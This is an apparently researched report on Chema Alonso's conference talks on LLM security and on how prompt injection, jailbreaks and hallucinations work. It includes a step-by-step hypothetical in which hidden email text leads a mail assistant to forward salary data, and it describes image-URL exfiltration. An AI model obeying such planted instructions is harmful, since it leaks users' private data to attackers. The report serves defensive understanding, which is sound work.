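# Chema Alonso's conference talks on hacking and securing LLM applications, 2023–2025

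## Where did Chema Alonso speak about LLM security, and how did audiences respond?

José María "Chema" Alonso Cebrián, born in Madrid in 1975, is a Spanish computer-security researcher and technology executive. He founded the security consultancy Informática 64 and worked there for 14 years. His research there included an attack on the strings that websites use to log in to their databases, which he presented at the Black Hat security conference in 2010. He is associated with FOCA, a program that extracts hidden information from the documents an organisation publishes, and Latch, an app that lets people lock their online accounts when not in use. In 2013 the Spanish telecoms company Telefónica made him chief executive of its new security subsidiary, ElevenPaths. He joined Telefónica's executive committee as Chief Data Officer in 2016 and later became Chief Digital Officer. In August 2025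 he moved to Cloudflare, an American company that delivers and protects websites, as vice president and head of international development.

Alonso often speaks at conferences, and artificial intelligence has been one of his subjects since at least 2019. However, no known recording, slides, abstract or eyewitness report documents a conference talk he gave between 2023 and 2025 on attacking or defending software built on large language models. The available evidence consists of conference line-ups that list him, several interviews and his blog.

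A large language model (LLM) is trained on text and produces its output one token (a word or word fragment) at a time. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses its output, often with access to documents, accounts or other programs. Telefónica's *CodeTalk4Devs*, for example, introduces programmers to LangChain, a toolkit that connects LLMs to services such as Gmail and GitHub. The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the application sends to the LLM with the user's text. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out actions with tools, such as sending email or running code.

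In a prompt injection attack, the model follows an attacker's text as if it were an instruction from the developer or user. The attack is indirect when the text is in material the application reads, such as a web page or an email. A jailbreak gets a model to produce content it was trained or instructed to refuse. The user is usually the attacker in a jailbreak but the victim in an indirect prompt injection.

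Some attacks on agents don't rely on prompt injection. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) discussed a case in which a safety filter let a coding agent start a malicious program and then blocked the agent's command to stop it. He agreed with a reader that this was not a classic prompt injection, because the model had never followed malicious instructions from the website involved.

### Conference appearances

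The security conference RootedCON listed Alonso among its 2023 speakers, with no title, abstract or biography. His name comes directly after that of Ángela Barriga Rodríguez, whose talk covered deepfakes (synthetic media that imitate a real person), the open-source tools for making them and ways to guard against them. The list runs talk descriptions and speakers' names together, so Alonso may have shared her session. He may equally have had his own, since another speaker, Román Ramírez, also appears with no description that is clearly his. Alonso had discussed deepfakes at an online event in 2021, which HWLibre's *OpenEXPO Virtual Experience* covers. Neither reading of the list supports a talk on LLM security, since making a deepfake is not an attack on an LLM application.

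Other people presented on AI security at RootedCON in these years. *Inteligencia Artificial Ofensiva* (Hernández and Escribano, 2023) surveyed the malicious uses of systems such as GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, and Javier del Pino gave guidelines for auditing LLMs in RootedCON's *LLM Security Audits 101* (2025). At the conference's Valencia edition, a researcher from Ideas Locas, a team in Telefónica's CDO division, taught the course described in RootedCON's *IA Cibersecurity Lab* (2024). Alonso was Telefónica's Chief Digital Officer, so his colleagues' work could easily be credited to him.

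In 2025 Alonso was linked to two broader technology events. CriptoTendencias' *Madrid se prepara para el Metaworld Congress 2025* announced him as a featured speaker at one of them, the Metaworld Congress in Madrid on 7 and 8 May. Its themes ranged from virtual reality and blockchain to cybersecurity and generative AI, so they give little indication of what he planned to discuss. Because the article appeared before the congress, it shows only that the organisers expected him.

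The other event is Nerdearla, a free conference for software developers and other technologists that began in Buenos Aires in 2014. According to El Cronista's *Nerdearla aterriza en Madrid*, its first Madrid edition was to open with a day online on 13 November 2025 and continue at La Nave, the city council's innovation centre. Alonso probably appeared at this edition. Nerdearla's speaker profile, *Chema Alonso*, gives his Cloudflare job title, so it dates from August 2025 or later, and Nerdearla's *Press Room* links to a 2025 post about the Madrid edition on his blog. However, the profile could belong to another edition, and no session title is confirmed.

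| Date | Event | Main audience | Confirmed title | Evidence for Alonso's part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | RootedCON | Security | None | Name on the speaker list |
| 7–8 May 2025 | Metaworld Congress, Madrid | General technology | None | Advance press notice |
| Probably 13–15 November 2025 | Nerdearla, Madrid | Developers | None | Undated speaker profile and a blog post about the event |

These three entries are a minimum. Alonso says his YouTube channel has all the talks and interviews he has managed to recover, but not everything he has done. His blog also lists more than 300 papers, posts and talks on hacking and security with AI. Either source could well include recordings or titles of other talks.

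Even a confirmed title might not show that Alonso discussed LLM security, because "AI and cybersecurity" can mean using AI to attack or defend computers, or attacking the AI application itself. The label can also be looser, as with his older talks. *Digital Titan*, DES's programme entry for a half-hour talk in May 2019, described the subject as some of the good and bad things that AI might bring, which is much broader than prompt injection.

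### Interviews on AI and security

Alonso's interviews from 2025 are better documented than his talks. The one closest to LLM security is his interview of Meredith Whittaker, who heads the non-profit foundation behind the encrypted messaging app Signal. It appeared on his blog, El Lado del Mal, as *Entrevista con Meredith Whittaker, Presidente de Signal. Transcripción y traducción al Español* (2025). Alonso told her that AI agents "can undermine directly the device security". Encryption protects a message as it travels between two phones, but an agent running on either phone might read it after the app has decrypted it.

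Whittaker took up the point, objecting to agents built into the operating system that act for the user with insecure access to large amounts of data. She wanted apps such as Signal to have a simple switch that shuts an agent out. Alonso added that it is difficult to refuse the terms for built-in AI because people who do so lose many features of their phone or computer. The exchange shows that by September 2025 Alonso was thinking about what agents can reach, but the detailed argument is Whittaker's, and neither described a specific attack.

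His other interviews that year covered broader topics. In a podcast published in May, he talked with the host, Jon Hernández, for almost two hours about the effects of AI on work, companies, education and society. In July, El Lado del Mal carried an interview of about an hour with Cylum Cybersecurity Talks on security, AI and technology in general. After moving to Cloudflare, he was the guest on the company's programme This Week in NET, in the episode *AI Agents Now Rank With the Top 3 Hacking Teams*. Part of that conversation was about AI agents that enter capture-the-flag contests, in which teams compete to solve hacking challenges. This is a different subject from hacking LLM applications.

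### Audience response

No press review, attendee's report, dated view count or published criticism has been found for any LLM security talk by Alonso, so there is no basis for saying whether audiences received such a talk well or badly.

The available attendance figures cover whole events. Nerdearla's *Full Content for LLMs* reports that the 2025 editions in Argentina and Spain together drew more than 12,000 people in person and more than 35,000 online. It is unknown how many of them saw Alonso. A view count from his YouTube channel would better indicate the size of his audience, but not whether viewers agreed with the talk.

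Press descriptions of Alonso are warm, but they concern his reputation or other subjects. Before the congress took place, CriptoTendencias called him one of the best-known Spanish-speaking hackers in the world. HWLibre described his 2021 appearance as "stellar" for its discussion of deepfakes. This coverage suggests that his name helps promote events, but it does not include audience reactions to what he said about LLMs.

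## Which attacks on LLM applications did he demonstrate, and why do they work?

No available record shows Alonso demonstrating an attack on an LLM application in a talk between 2023 and 2025. One talk from those years has a title and an abstract, and was clearly about the security of LLM applications. Nerdearla's *Agenda* gives the session title missing from his speaker profile, "Hacker & Developer Disrupted by GenAI", and lists the talk for Friday the 14th, from 12:40 to 13:30. The agenda omits the month, but an attendee's blog post, *Software testing, cybersecurity & AI in modern times* (2025), dates the Madrid event to 14 and 15 November 2025, which places Alonso on the Madrid programme.

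In the abstract, Alonso uses a series of sarcastic questions to propose giving an AI model all our data, leaving out security protections in case they slow it down, and making the model creative so that it can invent things. He then asks what could go wrong if we also add tools connected through MCP (the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of linking LLMs to other programs) and finally hand over the computer, email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

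Most of this is about access. Only the remark on creativity concerns the model's output, and it points to hallucination, false material that a model presents as fact. The abstract doesn't mention prompt injection, jailbreaks, a specific model or plans for a live demonstration. Fifty minutes would leave room for several demos, but the abstract would also fit a talk with only slides.

One picture in the attendee's post looks like a demo. It shows a step-by-step plan to destroy humanity, which includes developing a superintelligent AI. Another picture has a caption about the "nightmare" of web browsers built around AI. But the post never mentions Alonso, and the captions don't identify a speaker or a prompt, so the pictures could come from someone else's talk or from no talk at all. Even if the plan came from his talk, it would prove little, because an attacker couldn't use advice to build a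 superintelligent machine.

A few months later, in the abstract of *AI Weaknesses, Risks and Security Protections*, Alonso (2026) named the attacks that the Nerdearla abstract leaves implicit. He listed susceptibility to jailbreaking and prompt injection among the weaknesses of AI models, along with hallucinations, bias and inaccurate data. The talk was scheduled for 19 February, after the period this report covers, and its abstract doesn't describe a demo either.

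### How prompt injection works

Programmers usually try to keep a program's instructions separate from the data it processes, but an LLM has no built-in way to do this. Harang (2024) explained in *Practical LLM Security*, a talk at Black Hat USA, that control and data go into the same input. His slides include a harmless example in which a German sentence tells the model to forget about translating and just give the square root of 144. A translation program should have translated the sentence, but one reply on the slides calls it a clever request and gives the answer, 12.

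In this hypothetical example, which is not one of Alonso's demos, a company gives its staff a mail assistant, and an employee's inbox contains a message from an attacker.

1. The developer's system prompt tells the model to help the employee with email and to keep the contents private.
2. The employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages.
3. The application fetches the messages. The attacker's looks like a routine invoice, but at the bottom, in white letters on a white background, is a line telling the assistant to forward the latest message about salaries to an outside address.
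4. The application joins the system prompt, the request and the messages into one text and converts it into a single sequence of tokens. The white lettering no longer hides anything, because the model receives the words without their colour.
5. The model produces its output one token at a time, each depending on everything before it. If the hidden line has enough influence, the output includes a command to forward the salary message.
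6. The application carries out the command, which has the same format as any other command from the model.

The attack takes effect in the fourth step, when the model calculates the probability of each possible next token given the tokens of the system prompt (*s*), the user's request (*u*) and the emails (*e*), or p(next token | *s*, *u*, *e*). Nothing in that expression gives *s* more authority than *e*. If the model gives the system prompt more weight, that is because of its training.

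Developers use special tokens to mark where the system prompt ends and the user's turn begins, and AI companies train chat models to give the system prompt priority. A good model will therefore ignore many crude injections. But the markers are only more tokens in the same sequence, and the model has only learned from examples to tend to follow the system prompt first. That training doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse a forbidden action every time, as a correctly written permission check in an ordinary program does.

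That difference matters because attackers can keep trying. Harang pointed out that models sample their tokens at random, so an unlikely output will turn up eventually. If a hidden instruction succeeds once in a hundred attempts and the attacker sends 200 emails, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, assuming the attempts are independent. Real attempts are not independent, since a message that fails once will probably fail again if it is resent unchanged, but the attacker can easily reword it each time.

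Defenders can also use the same weakness against attackers. According to Handley (2026), in *La nueva defensa contra los ciberataques con IA no bloquea al hacker*, the security company Tracebit found that a sentence planted inside fake login credentials could stop an AI agent mid-attack. The sentence triggers the model's safety training when the agent reads the credentials. Tracebit has no authority over the attacker's agent, so this is good evidence that text an agent merely comes across can change what the agent does.

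### From direct to indirect attacks

Prompt injection was public knowledge before the first of these talks. Schulhoff's *Inyección de Prompt* cites four sources from 2022 when defining it: a paper by Branch and colleagues on hand-written inputs that mislead language models, a survey by Crothers and colleagues of the threats from machine-generated text, a tweet by Riley Goodside and a blog post by Simon Willison. Goodside showed that a user could get GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, to drop the developer's instructions by telling it to ignore them. Willison named the attack in September 2022 after SQL injection, an older attack on databases.

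In these early cases, the attacker typed the malicious text directly into the application. That limits the damage, because people who hijack their own chatbot session mostly affect themselves. They may also extract the system prompt or embarrass the company that runs the bot.

In 2023 Kai Greshake and colleagues showed that an attacker can target an LLM application without using it. Their paper, *Not what you've signed up for*, describes indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in content the application reads, such as a web page. Anyone who asked an assistant about that page could become a victim. The team tested the attack on Bing's chat assistant and on applications they had built. They presented the work at Black Hat that year, and Willison, in *Compromising LLMs*, called the paper the most thorough review of prompt injection attacks he had yet seen.

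If Alonso showed prompt injection on stage in 2023 or later, he was using a technique that other people had already discovered and published. He could still have found a new way to use it against a particular product, as security researchers often do, but we would need a record of the demo to know.

### How access changes the harm

The harm from an injection depends heavily on what the application can do. If the mail assistant can only summarise messages and show the summaries as plain text, an attacker can corrupt a summary, for instance by leaving out a warning from the bank or replacing a supplier's account number with their own. That could be expensive, but only if the employee acts on the false summary, and they may check the original message first.

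If the assistant can also send mail, the attack no longer depends on the employee doing anything wrong. The assistant sends the salary message outside the company while the employee waits for the summary. It could also send the attacker's text to everyone in the address book, and any colleague with the same assistant might then pass it on again. The hidden line is just as likely to work on the assistant in both versions, so all the added harm comes from the permission to send.

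Developers can easily miss an intermediate case, in which an assistant leaks data even though it has no permission to send anything. If the application displays images from the web, an attacker can use the hidden line to ask for a summary that contains an image whose address includes words from a private message. When the employee's computer loads the image, it sends those words to the attacker's server.

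This is why Alonso's list of accounts and credit cards is a reasonable description of the danger, though it doesn't name the attack. Each item lets a successful injection do more. He had made a similar point about agents to Meredith Whittaker two months earlier.

Programmers are particularly at risk because their agents often run commands. TIC's en la Web's *OWASP lo confirma* (2026) describes how an attacker could make an agent execute commands with real permissions by putting instructions in a product review, a support ticket or the README file that introduces a software project. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, follows 53 agent projects, of which 28 are coding agents. Loyola Marymount University writes in its notes on LLM security that an attacker can often trigger unauthorised actions because these systems generate code and respond to unstructured input.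 An agent that can run any code it writes can do whatever its account on the computer allows, while a mail assistant is limited to a short list of actions.

### Jailbreaks and hallucinations

A jailbreak tries to get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse. AI companies train these refusals with many examples, so whether a model refuses a new request depends partly on how closely it resembles those examples. The attacker looks for a wording that means the same thing but resembles them less. Once a wording becomes known, the company can train the model to refuse it, so a jailbreak that worked on one version may fail on the next. A conference demo therefore means little unless we know which model was tested and when.

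A successful jailbreak proves that the model's refusals are unreliable, but audiences can read too much into it. It doesn't always prove danger, because the answer may be wrong or freely available in a library. Jailbreaking a chatbot also doesn't show that an outsider could get at someone else's data, which is the risk that makes indirect prompt injection so serious for businesses.

Hallucinations don't require an attacker. Harang traced them to the same process as prompt injection. The model predicts likely next words, and a likely word can be false. He added that the model cannot take back a token it has produced, so an early mistake affects everything that follows. This is less of a problem than it was in 2024, because models now often reason at length before they answer and can correct earlier mistakes.

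Alonso's joke about making the model creative only partly fits this account. Developers can adjust how randomly a model chooses each token, and more randomness generally makes the output more surprising. But removing all randomness doesn't make a model truthful, because the most probable continuation may still be wrong.

An invented answer becomes a security problem when somebody relies on it. For example, a model that writes code sometimes refers to a software package that doesn't exist. An attacker who notices the name can publish a malicious package under it, and programmers who follow the model's output may then install it.

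### SQL injection and connection strings

Websites commonly use a language called SQL to query their databases. A careless programmer might build a query by pasting in whatever the visitor types:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = '` + visitor's text + `'`

The query finds the user whose name the visitor types. If the visitor types `' OR '1'='1` instead, the first quotation mark closes the name early and the database treats the rest as part of the command. Since 1 always equals 1, the query returns every user.

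Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and supplies the visitor's text separately as the placeholder's value. The database has already parsed the command, so nothing in the value can alter its structure. If someone types the malicious text, the database just searches for a user with that name.

The attack that Alonso presented at Black Hat DC in 2010, connection-string parameter pollution, exploits a similar mistake at an earlier stage. Before a website can query a database it has to log in, and it does so with a line of settings separated by semicolons. Some sites, such as web-based tools for managing databases, build that line from the username and password that the visitor enters:

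`Data Source=db1; Integrated Security=no; User ID=ana; Password=` + visitor's text

An attacker can enter a made-up password followed by `; Integrated Security=true`. The setting now appears twice, and the software that reads the line uses the last value. It ignores the username and password and logs in with the Windows account that runs the website. If that account has access to the database, the attacker gets in without knowing anyone's password. Programmers can reliably prevent this attack too, by building the line with a tool that puts quotation marks around each value, so that a semicolon in a password remains part of the password.

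No available abstract or interview shows Alonso comparing prompt injection to SQL injection, though he would be an obvious person to do so. His hacking career began with a 1998 paper on SQL injection, according to This Week in NET. The comparison was common among other speakers. For instance, the University of Vienna's *Sebastian Schrittwieser gave a talk at the WeAreDevelopers World Congress* reproduces an abstract that makes it.

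The three attacks do share a cause: a program joins text it should trust to text it should not, and whatever reads the result cannot tell them apart. But the comparison is misleading about the fix. SQL and connection strings have a strict grammar in which particular characters mark where a value ends and a command begins, so a programmer can neutralise those characters or send the value separately. Ordinary language has no equivalent. "Please forward this to Luis" could be an attack or a colleague's normal request that the employee would like the assistant to handle. The right response depends on who wrote it and what the employee wants. Ariel Fogel of OWASP made a similar argument at the Infosecurity Europe conference in June 2026, where, according to TIC's en la Web, he described prompt injection as a problem of architecture that the next patch will not fix.

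## What did he advise developers to do, and does the advice hold up?

The closest thing to developer advice in the available evidence is the abstract of Alonso's November 2025 talk at Nerdearla. Its sarcastic questions imply that developers should share less data with the model, keep security protections even if they slow it down, and think hard before connecting it to email and credit cards. Most of this is least privilege, which means giving a program only the access its task requires. The abstract was written to attract an audience and gives little detail about how he would want developers to build anything, though he may well have been more specific on stage.

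In the interview with Meredith Whittaker on his blog, El Lado del Mal, two months before Nerdearla, he also said that people need to understand what they are accepting when they agree to the terms for built-in AI. A developer could act on that by showing users which accounts an agent can reach. This would help with privacy but much less with prompt injection, because users who know exactly what their mail assistant can read are just as exposed to an instruction hidden in an email.

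Neither source covers guardrails (filters or second models that check what goes into or comes out of an LLM), checking model output, testing an application by attacking it, human approval or reviewing AI-written code. His many blog posts on AI may include advice on all of these. We also can't tell whether his advice changed between 2023 and 2025, because the only evidence from 2023 is his name on a speaker list. We can, however, compare current guidance with the advice his abstract implies and with the other measures that security teams commonly recommend.

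### The OWASP lists of 2023 and 2026

OWASP published its first list of the ten most serious risks for LLM applications in 2023. The latest revision came out on 3 August 2026. OWASP (2026) says that hundreds of AI security experts worked on it and that the research was based on thousands of real incidents. The table compares the new ranking, as given in Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, with the nearest entries from 2023.

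| 2026 rank | Risk in 2026 | Nearest entry in 2023 | 2023 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Prompt injection | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure | 6 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | Excessive agency | 8 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Supply chain vulnerabilities | 5 |
| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Training data poisoning | 3 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Model denial of service | 4 |
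| 7 | Misinformation | Overreliance | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | None | – |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | None | – |
| 10 | Improper output handling | Insecure output handling | 2 |

Two entries from 2023, insecure plugin design and model theft, are no longer listed separately. Plugins were an early way to give chatbots tools, so much of their risk now falls under excessive agency, which covers applications with more functions, permissions or independence than they need.

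The rise of excessive agency from eighth to third is the list's best support for Alonso's abstract. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the revision reflects the growing use of agents and of retrieval-augmented generation, in which an application looks up documents and adds them to the model's input. Retrieval brings in more text that an attacker may have written, and agents can do more damage after reading it. Alonso wasn't ahead of the field, though, since excessive agency was already on the list two years before his talk.

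Output handling, by contrast, fell from second place to last, but developers should still check what a model produces, because a risk can drop in the ranking when others become more urgent. The advice is also easy to follow. Developers should treat the model's output like text typed by a stranger. If the output goes into a database query, the program should send it as a parameter. If it goes onto a web page, the program should strip out any code and refuse to load images from unknown addresses, which would stop the image leak described earlier. These checks work well because they deal with formats that have strict rules, such as image addresses. A program has no comparably reliable way to recognise a false sentence in a summary.

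### Least privilege and the Agents Rule of Two

"Give it less access" is sound advice, but a developer still has to decide which access to remove. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published two weeks before Alonso's talk, offers a simple test. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these three properties:

- it processes input that an attacker could have written;
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
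- it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

Under Meta's rule, an agent must not work on its own if its task needs all three. A person has to supervise it, or the developer has to find another reliable way to check its actions.

Meta illustrates the problem with a hypothetical Email-Bot that, like the mail assistant in the earlier example, has all three properties: strangers can write to it, it reads a private inbox, and it can send mail. A developer could remove the first property by letting it read only messages from trusted senders, but that would make it much less useful. The second can hardly be removed, since the assistant's job is to read private mail. It is usually most practical to remove the third by having the assistant draft replies and letting the employee decide whether to send them.

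The rule is better for finding dangerous designs than for certifying that the others are safe. An agent with only two of the properties can still do harm. For example, one that reads web pages and can post messages, but has no private data, could publish an attacker's text under its owner's name. The categories can also be unclear. A message from a trusted colleague may quote an email from a stranger, and an assistant that only displays summaries is communicating with the outside world if it loads images. And if the agent keeps notes between sessions, an instruction it reads in one session could influence what it does in a later one, when it has different permissions.

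It is still more useful than a general warning about credit cards, because it shows that the danger comes from combining a credit card with text written by outsiders. A shopping agent that holds a credit card is fairly safe from injection if it buys only from a fixed catalogue written by its owner, but it becomes dangerous when it starts to read product reviews.

Permissions also need to be narrower than most accounts allow. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions it is authorised to take there. It recommends that security teams verify on whose behalf an agent acts and keep its tasks within set bounds. In the mail example, the assistant's login would let it send any message to anyone. A separate check in ordinary code could allow replies only to people already in the conversation. The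 hidden instruction to forward the salary message would then fail even if the model followed it.

Human approval works less reliably than such a check. Someone who approves fifty harmless actions a day will probably stop reading them closely and may then approve an attack. The approval screen can also mislead if the model writes the description of its own action, because an injected instruction can make that description sound harmless. The screen should instead show the real recipient and the full message, taken directly from the command. Developers should reserve approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as payments, so that people still read the requests closely.

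### Guardrails and testing by attack

Guardrails are attractive because a developer can add one without redesigning the application, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that attacks adapted to a particular defence could get past most of the published defences it examined. Willison (2025) discussed that result together with Meta's rule in *New prompt injection papers*. The two fit well because, if filters can't reliably stop injections, developers have to limit what a successful one can do.

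Filtering alone is weak because an attacker can keep trying. Suppose a guardrail stops 95% of attempts, and every attempt that gets past it works. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. With 14 attempts, it is slightly better than 50%.

The figure depends heavily on the attempts being independent. If the attacker sends the same message 100 times and the guardrail treats every copy alike, the chance of success stays at 5%. With ten different wordings, each sent ten times, the chance is about 40%. But dependence can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure and improve the next attempt.

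Cloudflare tried this on its own web application firewall, a filter that protects websites. *We tested our own WAF with frontier AI models* (2026) describes an automated tester that changed each request according to what the firewall had blocked or let through. The tester covered six categories of attack on a staging site and found gaps that Cloudflare considered worth fixing. The test doesn't measure how often prompt injection succeeds, because a website firewall is not an LLM guardrail. It does show what a test with a fixed list of attacks can miss, and it is more persuasive because Cloudflare was reporting faults in a product it sells.

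Developers who test an LLM application should work the same way. Testing with a list of well-known injections mainly measures whether the guardrail recognises them. Developers should reword any injection that fails and repeat each attempt several times, because the model's output varies. They should count the harmful actions the application carries out as well as the messages that get past the filter. If an injection gets through but the permission check stops the email, the design has worked.

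A good defense of filters is that attackers rarely get 100 unhindered attempts. If the security team cuts off a sender after three blocked messages, the attacker succeeds only if one of the first three attempts gets through, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With a better filter that stops 99.9% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is only about 9.5%. Blocked messages also warn the security team of an attack. Cloudflare's *How to prevent prompt injection* makes a modest version of this case, that guardrails and similar measures can help prevent attacks "or at least contain their damage".

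These benefits are smaller in some settings. An attacker can open new email accounts, and an instruction hidden on a public web page may reach thousands of assistants run by different companies, none of which sees the others' alerts. False alarms are also a problem. If a company receives 10,000 legitimate messages a day, a filter that wrongly blocks 1% of them would stop 100, and staff would soon ask for a weaker setting.

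*Agentic AI and Security* quotes a much bleaker view from the security expert Bruce Schneier: "We have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks." If he means that no system is guaranteed to be secure, that is consistent with the evidence on guardrails. But companies use plenty of systems that aren't fully secure. A mail assistant may be worth having if it occasionally produces a bad draft, but not if it occasionally sends out the payroll.

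Alonso has had a commercial interest in this question since he joined Cloudflare in August 2025. Cloudflare sells *AI Security for Apps*, which finds a company's LLM applications and filters the traffic to them. Cloudflare's *Block unsafe prompts targeting your LLM endpoints with Firewall for AI* presents prompt filtering as protection against several OWASP risks, including prompt injection, and says customers can turn it on without changing their application's code. They can do this because the filter sits between users and the application. From there it can inspect what users type, but it may miss an attacker's email that the application fetches from the mail server.

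The available evidence doesn't show Alonso recommending these products to developers. The Nerdearla abstract is mostly about data and access, and buying a filter wouldn't resolve either issue. He does promote Cloudflare more generally. Venegas (2026), in *Chema Alonso, hacker ético, sobre la importancia de Cloudflare*, reports him saying that removing Cloudflare from a country could affect its economy. If a recording from after August 2025 shows him recommending guardrails, listeners should consider his job, though the advice could still be good.

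### AI-written code

Judging by its title, "Hacker & Developer Disrupted by GenAI", Alonso's Nerdearla talk may have covered how AI changes programming. It is unknown whether he warned developers about AI-written code. The usual advice is to have a person review such code before using it, but this is getting harder as models write more code than people can read carefully.

By contrast, Kleppmann (2025) wrote in *Prediction* that he would rather have the AI prove that its code is correct than have humans review it. In formal verification, a programmer states precisely what a program must do or must never do, and someone writes a mathematical proof that it complies. A small, trusted program checks each step of the proof. This suits LLMs because their hallucinations do little harm in a proof. If the model invents a false step, the checker rejects the proof and the model has to try again.

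Less than a year later, this worked on a large scale. Anthropic and its partner Theorem report in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) that the AI model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Such proofs used to take experts years of work, so advice from 2023 that treated human review as the only realistic check on AI-written code would now be out of date.

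EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs cover 239 small test programs, each of which feeds data into one of the libraries. Claude proved that, in a modelled computing environment, these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check on any input under 64 MB. An ordinary test tries only some of those inputs. But a program can run without crashing and still show one customer another customer's invoices. To rule that out, someone has to write down who may see which invoices, and proving that the program follows that rule would not reveal a mistake in the rule itself.

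The project also examined existing libraries, so it is evidence that AI can check code, but not that AI-written code is safe. Verifying code also doesn't remove prompt injection, because a fully verified mail program with no memory errors would still forward the salary message.

Verification has become more urgent because attackers have the same tools. Anthropic writes that AI can now easily find and exploit bugs in most software, and Alonso told Venegas in November 2026 that AI can exploit vulnerabilities with a single prompt. Developers who use coding agents can apply least privilege, which Alonso's abstract implies, during development. An agent that runs in a sandbox (an isolated environment), with no passwords and little network access, can do less harm if an attacker misleads it.
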